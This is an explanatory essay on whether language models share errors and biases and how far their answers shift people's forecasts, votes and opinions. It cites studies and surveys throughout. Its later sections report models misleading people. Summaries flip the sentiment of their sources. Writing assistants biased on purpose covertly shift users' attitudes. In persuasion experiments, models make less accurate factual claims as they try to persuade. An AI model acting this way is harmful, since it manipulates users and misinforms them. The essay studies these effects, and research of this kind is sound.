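Suppose a model is given questions with two possible answers. On each question it gives one answer 60% of the time, and that answer is right on half the questions. If preference optimization multiplies the odds of that answer by 7.4 (e²), the model will give it 92% of the time. Accuracy stays at 50%, but the error correlation between two copies of the model rises from 0.04 to 0.70.

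By coincidence, the main result of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) is also 0.70, in this case the correlation between the errors of copies of the same model. The study simulated prediction markets, where traders bet on answers and the price reflects their combined judgement. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model with about 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), traded over three rounds on 50 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. At an error correlation of 0.70, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy, a difference within the margin of error. Markets with 5, 20 or 40 copies did no better.

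Part of the 0.70 may come from the market, because each copy saw the current price before it traded. When copies of the same model answered separately, their error correlation was between 0.59 and 0.65.

To find the cause, Begin and colleagues measured the correlation between copies of Tulu 3 before and after preference optimization:

| Model and stage of training | Error correlation between copies | Ten copies are worth | Accuracy |
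|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining only | 0.36 | 2.3 | 58.7% |
| Tulu 3 8B, before preference optimization | 0.56 | 1.7 | 64.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after | 0.80 | 1.2 | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3 70B, before | 0.47 | 1.9 | 67.9% |
| Tulu 3 70B, after | 0.75 | 1.3 | 78.1% |

In a similar pair of models from Princeton, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the first model was barely better than guessing, and guesses correlate weakly. At 70 billion parameters, preference optimization also raised accuracy by ten percentage points, so anyone who asks only once is much better off with the later version.

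These figures compare copies of one model, so the correlation mostly measures how consistently the model repeats itself. A model that always gave the same answers would have a correlation of 1 with its copy, whatever its biases were. The experiment therefore shows that preference optimization makes a model more consistent, but not that it makes Meta's models more like Google's. Testing that would require comparing model families before and after preference optimization, and Begin and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

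The paper compares finished models from four families: Llama, Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4. The correlation between models' errors was 0.40 for models from different families and 0.68 for models from the same family. Randomness in the answers makes the families look less alike than they are. Dividing 0.40 by 0.68 corrects for this and gives a correlation of about 0.58 between the families' underlying tendencies to err, though this calculation is not in the paper.

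All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit common misconceptions. Models trained on text containing the same misconceptions will probably share more errors on it than on ordinary questions.

It is less clear whether raters push different developers' models in the same direction. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) compared models' reviews of 742 books with readers' reviews on the website Goodreads. Readers' average score for a book could fall anywhere from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), while the averages for Llama 2's chat version were mostly above 0.85. Other developers' models showed similar narrowing, and Wu and colleagues suspect that preference training is the cause. If so, raters would have introduced this shared bias, since the reviews people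 write are far more mixed.

Other leanings survive preference training. Christian and colleagues studied reward models, which developers build from ordinary language models and use to score answers during preference optimization. Among one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, a reward model built from Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. One built from Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The same difference appeared in all 21 comparisons between finished Llama and Gemma models of various sizes. Similar raters can therefore make models alike in some respects, such as a habit of praise, and leave them different in others.

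### Searches that return the same pages

A chatbot that searches the web writes its answer partly from the pages it finds. Two models with nothing else in common can therefore repeat the same mistake if they find the same page.

Political news provides an example. In September 2026, Politico's magazine published an audit of seven chatbots by two analysts from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. The analysts asked about US midterm candidates and issues covered by 12 "pink slime" sites, which look like independent local news outlets but are partisan. Six of the sites leaned left and six leaned right. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results. The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of 168 answers, ranging from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

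Left-leaning pink slime sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts think this may be because the left-leaning sites publish much more often. If so, models can share a political lean because one side publishes more material, without any preference in the models. The analysts chose topics that the sites had covered, so the audit does not show how often chatbots cite these sites in general. It also counted citations rather than false statements, and only 7.7% of answers cited pink slime sites alone.

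A study of Japan's 2026 general election shows how hard it is to separate the effects of retrieval from those of training. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to recommend a party to 36,300 invented voters. When the voter held left-leaning views on issues such as defence, all five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party much more often, although other parties took similar positions. For voters who opposed amending the constitution, the party's share of recommendations was 37 to 98 percentage points higher than for voters who stated no view. Miyazaki and Hall point to the search results as an explanation, because the party's website and newspaper are open to AI systems, while major Japanese newspapers block them.

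The researchers' own follow-up weakens the retrieval explanation. When they turned web search off, the effect stayed as strong or grew slightly stronger in GPT-4o Mini and Grok. It became much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini but did not disappear. Grok had also shown some of the largest effects while citing mainly national newspapers. Retrieval may explain part of the convergence in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini, but the rest must come from training.

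Chatbots also seem to find mostly different pages. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared the citations of ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity, and found that 96.4% of the cited pages and 89% of the websites appeared in only one of the four systems. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that the 100 sites cited most by ChatGPT's search and by Google's AI Overviews overlapped by only 24%, although Wikipedia came first in both. Even using the same sources makes a limited difference to the answer. *Ask Again* (2026) found that when ChatGPT ran the same search twice, its two ranked lists had a similarity of 0.82 if it cited the same websites and 0.77 if it did not. Different pages can carry the same press release or agency report, so low overlap does not prove that the information is independent. But it suggests that the same page reaches several chatbots less often than the midterm audit implies.

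Users can also create the dependence by pasting one chatbot's answer into another for a second opinion. United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake*, an opinion article that presents no data, argues that the second model tends to build on the first answer instead of questioning it. If so, users may mistake agreement between the two for an independent check.

### Old errors and new ones

People wrote most of the text that models learn from, so some shared biases are ordinary human errors. When a model repeats a misconception that most of a group already holds, it reinforces the error and may persuade the few members who had been right. The main risk from inherited errors is therefore that old mistakes become harder to correct.

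But models do not simply repeat what most people believe. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models about 50 popular myths, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8%, Llama 3.3 22% and GPT-4o 24%. Koopman and Zuccon compared these rates with human results of 51% and 63%.

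The test favoured the models. Every statement counted as false, so a model that tended to answer "false" would have scored well. The myths come from a well-known book that debunks them, and the models' training text probably included its arguments. At least one of the myths, that psychiatric labels stigmatize people and cause harm, is debatable. Shared bias also depends on whether different models accepted the same myths, which the percentages do not show.

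A passage arguing that the myth was true could also weaken this resistance. When Koopman and Zuccon supplied one, acceptance rose to 65% for Llama 3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, though Llama 4 accepted only 4%. Passages from an ordinary web collection usually lowered acceptance. A search can therefore correct an inherited error or bring one back, depending on which passages it returns.

A newer experiment suggests which human errors models are likely to inherit. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on text with contradictory answers to the same questions. When the wrong answers varied at random, a model with 86 million parameters favoured the correct one 59% of the time. When the wrong answers followed a consistent false rule, models of every size generally showed no preference for the truth. These models are tiny, and they did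 favour the truth over one false rule of a different kind. If large models behave similarly, training filters out people's scattered mistakes but keeps those that many texts repeat in the same form. Famous myths would then be easy for models to reject, because so many authors have refuted them. An error that experts and the public both accept would be more likely to survive, and no test based on known myths could detect it.

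### Making models differ

Begin and colleagues also tried several ways of making agents less alike, using the same kind of question:

| Method | Error correlation | Ten agents are worth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 0.60 | 1.6 | 70.4% |
| A different role for each copy | 0.44 | 2.1 | 73.2% |
| A different level of randomness for each copy | 0.45 | 2.0 | 66.0% |
| Different model families | 0.40 | 2.2 | not given |

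Roles such as sceptic or domain expert seem to be the simplest option, since they need only one model. They did not lower accuracy, and the apparent gain of three percentage points is within the margin of error. More randomness lowers the correlation because it adds separate mistakes to each agent's answers. At the highest randomness setting that Begin and colleagues tested for a whole group, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 61.9%. In Wu and colleagues' study, neither randomness nor asking models to write as particular people restored the variety of human book reviews.

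The figure of 2.2 for mixed families applies when all ten agents come from different families. With five agents from each of two families, many pairs are still copies of the same model, and the published correlations imply an effective number of about 1.9.

Mixing families also helps little when one model checks another. If two models each accept a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept it is p² + ρp(1 − p). Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that choosing the second model from another family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. With p = 10%, that would reduce joint failures only from 4.2% to 3.3%. They tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false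 claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the second model's accuracy usually matters more than who made it.

Specialised fine-tuning, such as the extra forecasting training in Aitchison and colleagues' study, can make a model different without making it worse, because it can add information that other models lack. The type of training matters, however. When Itzhak and colleagues changed the general example answers used in training, the models largely kept their biases. Forecasting training relies on questions whose outcomes are already known, and few long-range forecasts or disputed policy questions have known outcomes.

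## How far people and institutions use models as sources and analysts

How far a shared bias spreads depends on how many people consult models, how often they do so, how much weight they give the answers, and whether they check them elsewhere.

Most published figures count users, which covers only the first two parts. Suppose that models overestimate some quantity by 10 points. In one town, half the residents ask a model and move their estimates a tenth of the way towards its answer. In another town of the same size, a tenth of the residents ask and move half the way. If the residents' own errors cancel out, the average estimate ends up 0.5 points too high in both towns, although the first has five times as many users. If half the users in the second town check the answer, find the mistake and return to their own estimates, that town's average ends up only 0.25 points too high.

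Frequency also depends on the subject. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes every day may never ask it about an election.

### How many people ask, and about what

In February 2026, researchers at Pew, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that about half of them used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily. About four in ten used them to search for information. (The broadcaster NPR, in *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), gives this figure as 42% of users, but Pew's percentage is of all adults, so the share of users is nearer eight in ten.)

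More people read model-written answers than use chatbots, because some only read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read these summaries, and another one in ten were unsure whether they had.

Fewer people use chatbots for particular subjects. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, asked another Pew sample about eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot. A quarter of adults used one to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The widest survey on news is the annual one by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, which covered 48 countries and territories in 2026. Its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026),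 a poll of 1,036 US adults, asked where people get information about the government.

| What people use chatbots for | Share | Who and when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | about 40% | US adults, February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Health, for at least one of eight reasons | 34% | US adults, June 2026 | Kikuchi and colleagues |
| News | 13% | US adults, February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues |
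| News, at least weekly | 10% | 48 markets, 2026 | Reuters Institute |
| Information about the government, at least daily | 11% | US adults, July–August 2026 | AP-NORC |
| First place to check news about the midterm elections | 4% | US adults, July–August 2026 | AP-NORC |

The use of chatbots for news is growing unevenly. It doubled in South Korea, to 14%, but did not rise in the United States, Britain, France or Germany, and Britain had the lowest rate, at 4%. Few people use chatbots heavily for news. In an August 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 2% of Americans said they got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 75% never. Only 1% of people worldwide call AI their main source of news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). People who do use chatbots for news tend to follow the news closely and read several outlets, so they can compare a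 chatbot's answer with more sources than most people can.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for political information vary with the wording of the question. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 US adults, found that 44% used chatbots at least occasionally to inform themselves about politics. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May survey in which 15% of voters planned to get political information from a chatbot, but a much larger share were likely to come across AI answers about the election while searching.

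### Trust and checking

In the AP-NORC poll, Americans trusted chatbots less than any of the other 14 sources of government information. Only 7% trusted them a great deal or quite a bit, and 71% trusted them only a little or not at all. Nine percent said they would be very likely to accept something as fact if an AI system had verified it, compared with 49% if scientists had.

Most of the people in these averages don't use chatbots for the purpose in question. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of people who used chatbots for news trusted news from them, compared with 17% of everyone else and 20% of all respondents. Trust may lead people to use chatbots, or use may build trust, and a single survey can't show which. Either way, a public that mostly distrusts chatbots can include a minority who give chatbots' answers a lot of weight.

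Satisfaction among health users is higher still. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% considered the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% of little or no help. But a wrong diagnosis can also seem helpful, especially if it is clear and reassuring. Measuring how far an answer changes someone's judgement requires an experiment, because stated trust and satisfaction don't show it.

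The Reuters Institute asked people who use chatbots for news how often they click through to the original source. Across 27 markets, 42% said always or often, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The institute's chapter on chatbots gives a figure of 4% because it counts all respondents, only about 9% of whom use chatbots for news.

People probably overstate how often they click, and many click for reasons other than checking. About half of those who clicked through from a chatbot wanted more detail. But people who came from chatbots were more likely than those who came from search engines or social media to want to verify the story or find out about its source. NewscastStudio's *Public use of generative AI grows* (2025), which covers an earlier Reuters Institute survey, also reports that few people clicked the links in AI answers in search results. Only half of those who had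 seen such answers trusted them, and many said they checked elsewhere, particularly on health and politics.

Opening a page that a model cites shows whether the model reported it accurately, but not whether the page is right. Checking the claim itself requires a source prone to different errors, and people are becoming less likely to come across one without looking for it. When Americans want to know whether news about the midterms is true, 37% start with an internet search, far more than start anywhere else. The results now often begin with a summary written by a model. A third of those who use chatbots for news also ask them to judge how reliable a news source is. In both cases, people who believe they are checking a claim independently may be consulting another model.

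### How many sources users really have

ChatGPT dominates the American chatbot market. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of adults used it, up from 34% a year earlier. About half of adults used any chatbot, so nearly nine in ten chatbot users used ChatGPT. About a quarter of adults used Google's Gemini, followed by Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI, and about one in ten or fewer used Grok, Claude or Character.ai. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covers six countries, found that use was less concentrated, with 22% using ChatGPT in a given week and 34% using any generative AI system.

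The formula for the effective number of forecasters can be adapted to providers. If H is the sum of the squared market shares and ρ is the error correlation between different providers' models, the public has the equivalent of 1/[H + ρ(1 − H)] independent sources. This assumes that everyone who asks the same provider gets the same error and that all models are equally accurate. The market shares below are invented, because Pew's percentages overlap.

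| Market | Effective sources if ρ = 0 | Effective sources if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1 | 1 |
| Three providers with 70%, 20% and 10% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Five equal providers | 5 | 1.7 |
| Twenty equal providers | 20 | 1.9 |

Breaking up a concentrated market would greatly increase the effective number of sources if the models' errors were independent. But at a correlation of 0.5, roughly the estimate for Spiro's three models after removing outcome noise, even twenty equal providers are worth less than two independent ones. More competition would then help much less than making the models differ. The formula overstates the problem to the extent that the same provider makes different errors when questions are worded differently.

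Counting products can also overstate the number of sources, because many specialised products run on the same few models. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander explains that an AI forecasting service is usually a model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Customers of two different services may therefore be relying on the same model.

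### Models in institutions

Gottfried and colleagues report that 38% of employed Americans use chatbots for tasks at work. That figure does not distinguish between tidying up an email and assessing a borrower. Institutions seldom publish how much weight their staff give to a model's analysis, and intelligence agencies and government analysts keep their use of models mostly secret.

Journalism and professional forecasting are clearer cases. The Reuters Institute reports that news organisations have been adopting generative AI in much of their newsgathering and production over the past year, generally on the principle that a person stays involved. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), uses AI in everything from writing questions to writing reports. The company says in *Not So Fast* that people always take part in its work for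 clients.

In finance, the most striking accounts come from founders selling AI systems. One told Alexander that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another reported beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to perform independently of whether the market rose. Alexander believed them, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it, so these cases do not show how AI-guided trading usually turns out.

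When institutions use models, the output reaches people who have never used a chatbot. A reader who distrusts AI may still read an article whose background research came from a model, and a company's board may receive a report that a model drafted. Human review helps only if the reviewer can spot the model's errors. An editor who approves a model's summary without first reading the documents contributes less independent judgement than one who has read them.

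### From looking up facts to delegating judgement

A voter who asks a model which candidate to support relies on it for facts and also to decide which ones matter and how to weigh them. The voter cannot check the answer on an official website, as they could if they had asked for the date of the election.

NPR describes how one conversation can move from the first kind of question to the second. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, asked ChatGPT to list the races on his ballot, then described his political views and spent hours comparing candidates with its help. ChatGPT's reply included a disclaimer that it should not tell him how to vote. On immigration, it gave several specific positions for the sitting senator but few for her challenger, because it had found less material about the challenger. Leaving out unsupported claims was reasonable, but the comparison depended on how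 much each candidate had published.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies how AI persuades people about politics, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum to a chatbot and asked which candidate best matched his views. In the Verasight poll, however, 63% of American respondents were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

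Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that chatbots may select points that reinforce a voter's existing leaning, making the voter more confident without teaching them much. This pushes users further in the direction they already lean, so unlike a shared bias, it can divide a group without moving its average.

### Forecasting as a case of delegated judgement

Forecasting is the best-measured case of delegated judgement, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Delegating forecasts has also become cheap, and an AI forecaster will answer almost any question on request. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that prediction markets cover only a small selection of questions.

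The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are "market questions", taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In July 2026 the institute published its main result, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them.

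The institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is low enough to rule out equal accuracy. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. In early results on dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

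A high p-value may mean only that there are too few data to tell two forecasters apart, so it doesn't prove that they are equally good. The institute itself cautions that the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, that the statistical adjustment linking their questions to newer ones becomes less reliable with time, and that the margins of error overlap a lot. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. A pseudonymous analyst adds in *The Copier Line* (2026) that the human score on market questions is based on only 57 resolved questions, and that 442 of 527 entries did worse than the market price they had been shown.

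Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer, objects to the human baseline and to the questions. The superforecasters in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their estimates as news arrives. Research from the original Good Judgment Project found that teams consistently beat individuals. The company also argues that many market questions can be answered largely from existing data, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Governments and companies more often want forecasts about new political situations for which there is little data.

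Superforecasters had raised similar doubts before the result. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes from a survey by the institute in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. Some respondents thought this would mean little, and one pointed out that with enough entries, an AI would eventually pass by luck.

Metaculus has people and bots forecast the same questions each season, which avoids the problem of an old baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 93.5% of the time.

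| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus reports a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring tournament, which had 297 scored questions, so the result is consistent with a modest advantage for either side. Good Judgment had cited these tournaments as a more recent comparison in which professionals led "by a large margin", but the 2026 results no longer support that claim.

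Individual professionals have kept more of their advantage over the bots than the professional team has. In the summer, four of the ten professionals did better than every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the harm from adding weaker bots outweighed any benefit from extra variety. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots did better in the separate Metaculus Cup, where they held five of the top ten places in August. De Neufville works with a company whose AI system took third place in the spring cup.

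On short-range questions with clear answers, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Good Judgment's objection about question types still applies to long-range and unusual questions, which neither competition tests well. Policy decisions often depend on the answers to conditional questions, such as how a police budget cut would affect crime. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at such questions.

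Most people also use general chatbots rather than these specialised systems. Alexander estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind them and expected ordinary models to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. If that is right, a typical user with no training in forecasting already has good reason to prefer a chatbot's estimate to their own.

### Better models and less visible errors

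How much weight a model deserves depends on its accuracy relative to the user's. The weight on advice is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves after seeing it. If the person's errors and the model's are independent and unbiased, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

σ²(person)/[σ²(person) + σ²(model)]

where σ is the typical size of each one's error. A model exactly as accurate as the user deserves a weight of 50%. If its typical error is half the user's, it deserves 80%, and at a quarter of the user's error, 94%. Growing deference is therefore what sensible people would do as models improve, even if none of them becomes lazier or more gullible.

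The same improvement gives users fewer chances to discover what the model still gets wrong. Someone who asks ten factual questions a week and checks one answer in ten will find an error about every five weeks if the model is wrong 20% of the time. If it is wrong 2% of the time, finding one takes about a year, and by then the person may have stopped checking. The user is still much better off with the second model, because far fewer wrong answers get through. But users are less likely to suspect the errors that remain, and Kim and colleagues' exam results suggest that more accurate models are also more likely to make the same errors as one another.

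As chatbots become more accurate about elections, their remaining errors can shift from wrong facts to missing ones. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI before the 2026 midterms, found that accuracy was improving but that answers to common voter questions were incomplete and inconsistent. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* likewise reports that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious errors of earlier models but give a less complete picture than state and local sources. A voter who might catch a wrong date by checking a leaflet is unlikely to notice that an answer left out an option for voting by mail. However, McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong in November.

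Even a user who checks every forecast a model makes may miss a bias. If the model gives an event a 30% chance and the event happens, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. For forecasts near 50%, chance shifts the average signed error over n questions by about 0.5/√n. A bias of five percentage points is twice as large as this random error only after about 400 resolved questions, which is more than most people will ever ask and follow up.

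Comparing a model with experts will not expose an error that they share. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI helped to solve one in November. Some experts dispute the consistent pattern, and one surprise is weak evidence. But anyone who had checked an AI forecast of AI progress against the superforecasters' would have found that the two agreed.

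## How much a model's answer changes one person's judgement

A model's accuracy determines how much weight its answers deserve, but not how much weight people give them. To measure that, psychologists ask a person for an estimate, show them some advice and then ask for a final estimate. They calculate the weight on advice as

(final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person gives a bill a 40% chance of becoming law, sees a model's estimate of 70%, and settles on 52%. The person has moved 12 of the 30 points towards the model's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.4. The new estimate therefore combines 40% of the model's error with 60% of the person's original error. If the best possible estimate was 50%, the model has helped, because the person was 10 points too low and is now only 2 points too high. But someone who had started at 50% and given the model the same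 weight would now be 8 points too high.

The measure stops working when the advice is close to the first estimate. People's answers shift by a few points when they think again, whatever the advice. If the model had said 42% and the person had moved from 40% to 45%, the weight would be 2.5, and a move down to 39% would give −0.5. If the model had said exactly 40%, the formula would divide by zero. Researchers often drop such cases or limit the weight to between 0 and 1. But in these cases the model confirms what the person already thinks, which may make them much more confident.

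### Direct advice

When the answer is a choice between options, researchers count how often people switch to the adviser's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this the switch fraction. Neither measure shows whether people were right to rely on the advice, since they can make a mistake by ignoring a good adviser as well as by following a bad one.

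In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), participants judged whether a set of 12 faces was more sad or more happy overall. They then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. Across 300 trials each, they changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. The AI was a biased algorithm built for this one task, not a chatbot. Some of the changes may have come from doubts people already had, because disagreements are most likely when the faces are evenly mixed.

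Forecasting allows a test closer to everyday use. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the price of a dollar in roubles and the number of commercial flights on New Year's Eve 2023. Everyone had to consult an AI assistant at least once. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another used the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group used an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

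The table gives errors in units of the control group's standard deviation, so lower is better.

| Assistant | Individual error | Group error | Individual error without the Bitcoin question | Group error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

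Both GPT-4 assistants made individuals more accurate, by 24% and 28%, a difference within the margin of error. This is surprising because the overconfident assistant was a poor forecaster. When the researchers asked it the six questions directly, all its answers were too high, by 13% to 471%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may help people even when its own forecasts are bad.

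One question, which asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, distorts these results. Some people may have confused the hash rate, which measures the network's computing power, with Bitcoin's price. The overconfident assistant suggested larger numbers, and its users' median answer was about 100,000 times higher than other people's and much closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced individual error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

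Leaving out the Bitcoin question changes the group results more. Without it, the group with the overconfident assistant had nearly twice the control group's error, although its members were individually more accurate. An upward bias that the whole group had absorbed would produce this pattern. But Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave the question out after seeing the data, and they conclude only that the assistants did not consistently harm the group's forecast. They also don't make clear whether "group error" means the error of the median forecast or the median of the members' errors.

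On all six questions, individual errors varied less in both GPT-4 groups than in the control group. This suggests that the forecasts had become more alike, though the paper does not report how widely the forecasts themselves varied. Every group had a model, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done on their own.

### Summaries

Someone who reads only a summary usually has no first estimate, so researchers cannot calculate the weight on advice. They instead compare people who read the summary with people who read the original.

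Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that models' summaries changed the sentiment of the source, for example from neutral to negative, in 26% of cases. To see whether this affects decisions, they had 70 people read either product reviews or models' summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Both the paper and the university describe this as people being 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, an increase of about 62%.

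The result does not apply to typical summaries, because the researchers chose ones that had drastically changed the framing, such as from negative to positive. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), found that, across four models, between 1.4% and 2.2% of summaries of Amazon reviews turned a negative review into a positive one. If 2% of summaries did this and each raised willingness to buy by 32 points, the average effect across all summaries would be about 0.6 points.

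The models turned positive reviews into neutral summaries much more often, in 6% to 7% of cases for three models and 21% for the fourth. All four therefore tended to tone down praise, which would more plausibly reduce sales than raise them. The purchase figures are also based on what people said they would do, not on actual purchases.

### Help with writing

A writing assistant's suggestions appear as continuations of the user's sentence, so people may not think of them as advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), people with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph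 supporting that side, and most did not notice that the assistant was biased. Their answers to a later survey on social media shifted in the same direction. The researchers had not yet established how long the change lasts.

In March 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues published a larger study in *Science Advances* that tested 2,582 people on several societal issues. Biased autocomplete suggestions changed attitudes more than similar suggestions shown as static text, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) puts the shift at nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or about an eighth of the full range.

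The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. These participants chose to reject the suggestions, so they may differ from the rest in other ways. But their shift suggests that reading suggestions while writing an argument can be enough to change the writer's attitude.

### Conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion, with 76,977 British participants and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation in which a model tried to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position. Those who disagreed at the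 start moved 15.2 points.

A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained, so a ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points.

The number of factual claims a model made best predicted how persuasive it was. Instructing models to use facts and evidence raised their average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The extra facts were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. False claims did not seem to persuade better than true ones, since telling a model to invent evidence did not significantly increase its effect. People were moved by the amount of information and apparently did not discount it enough for being less reliable.

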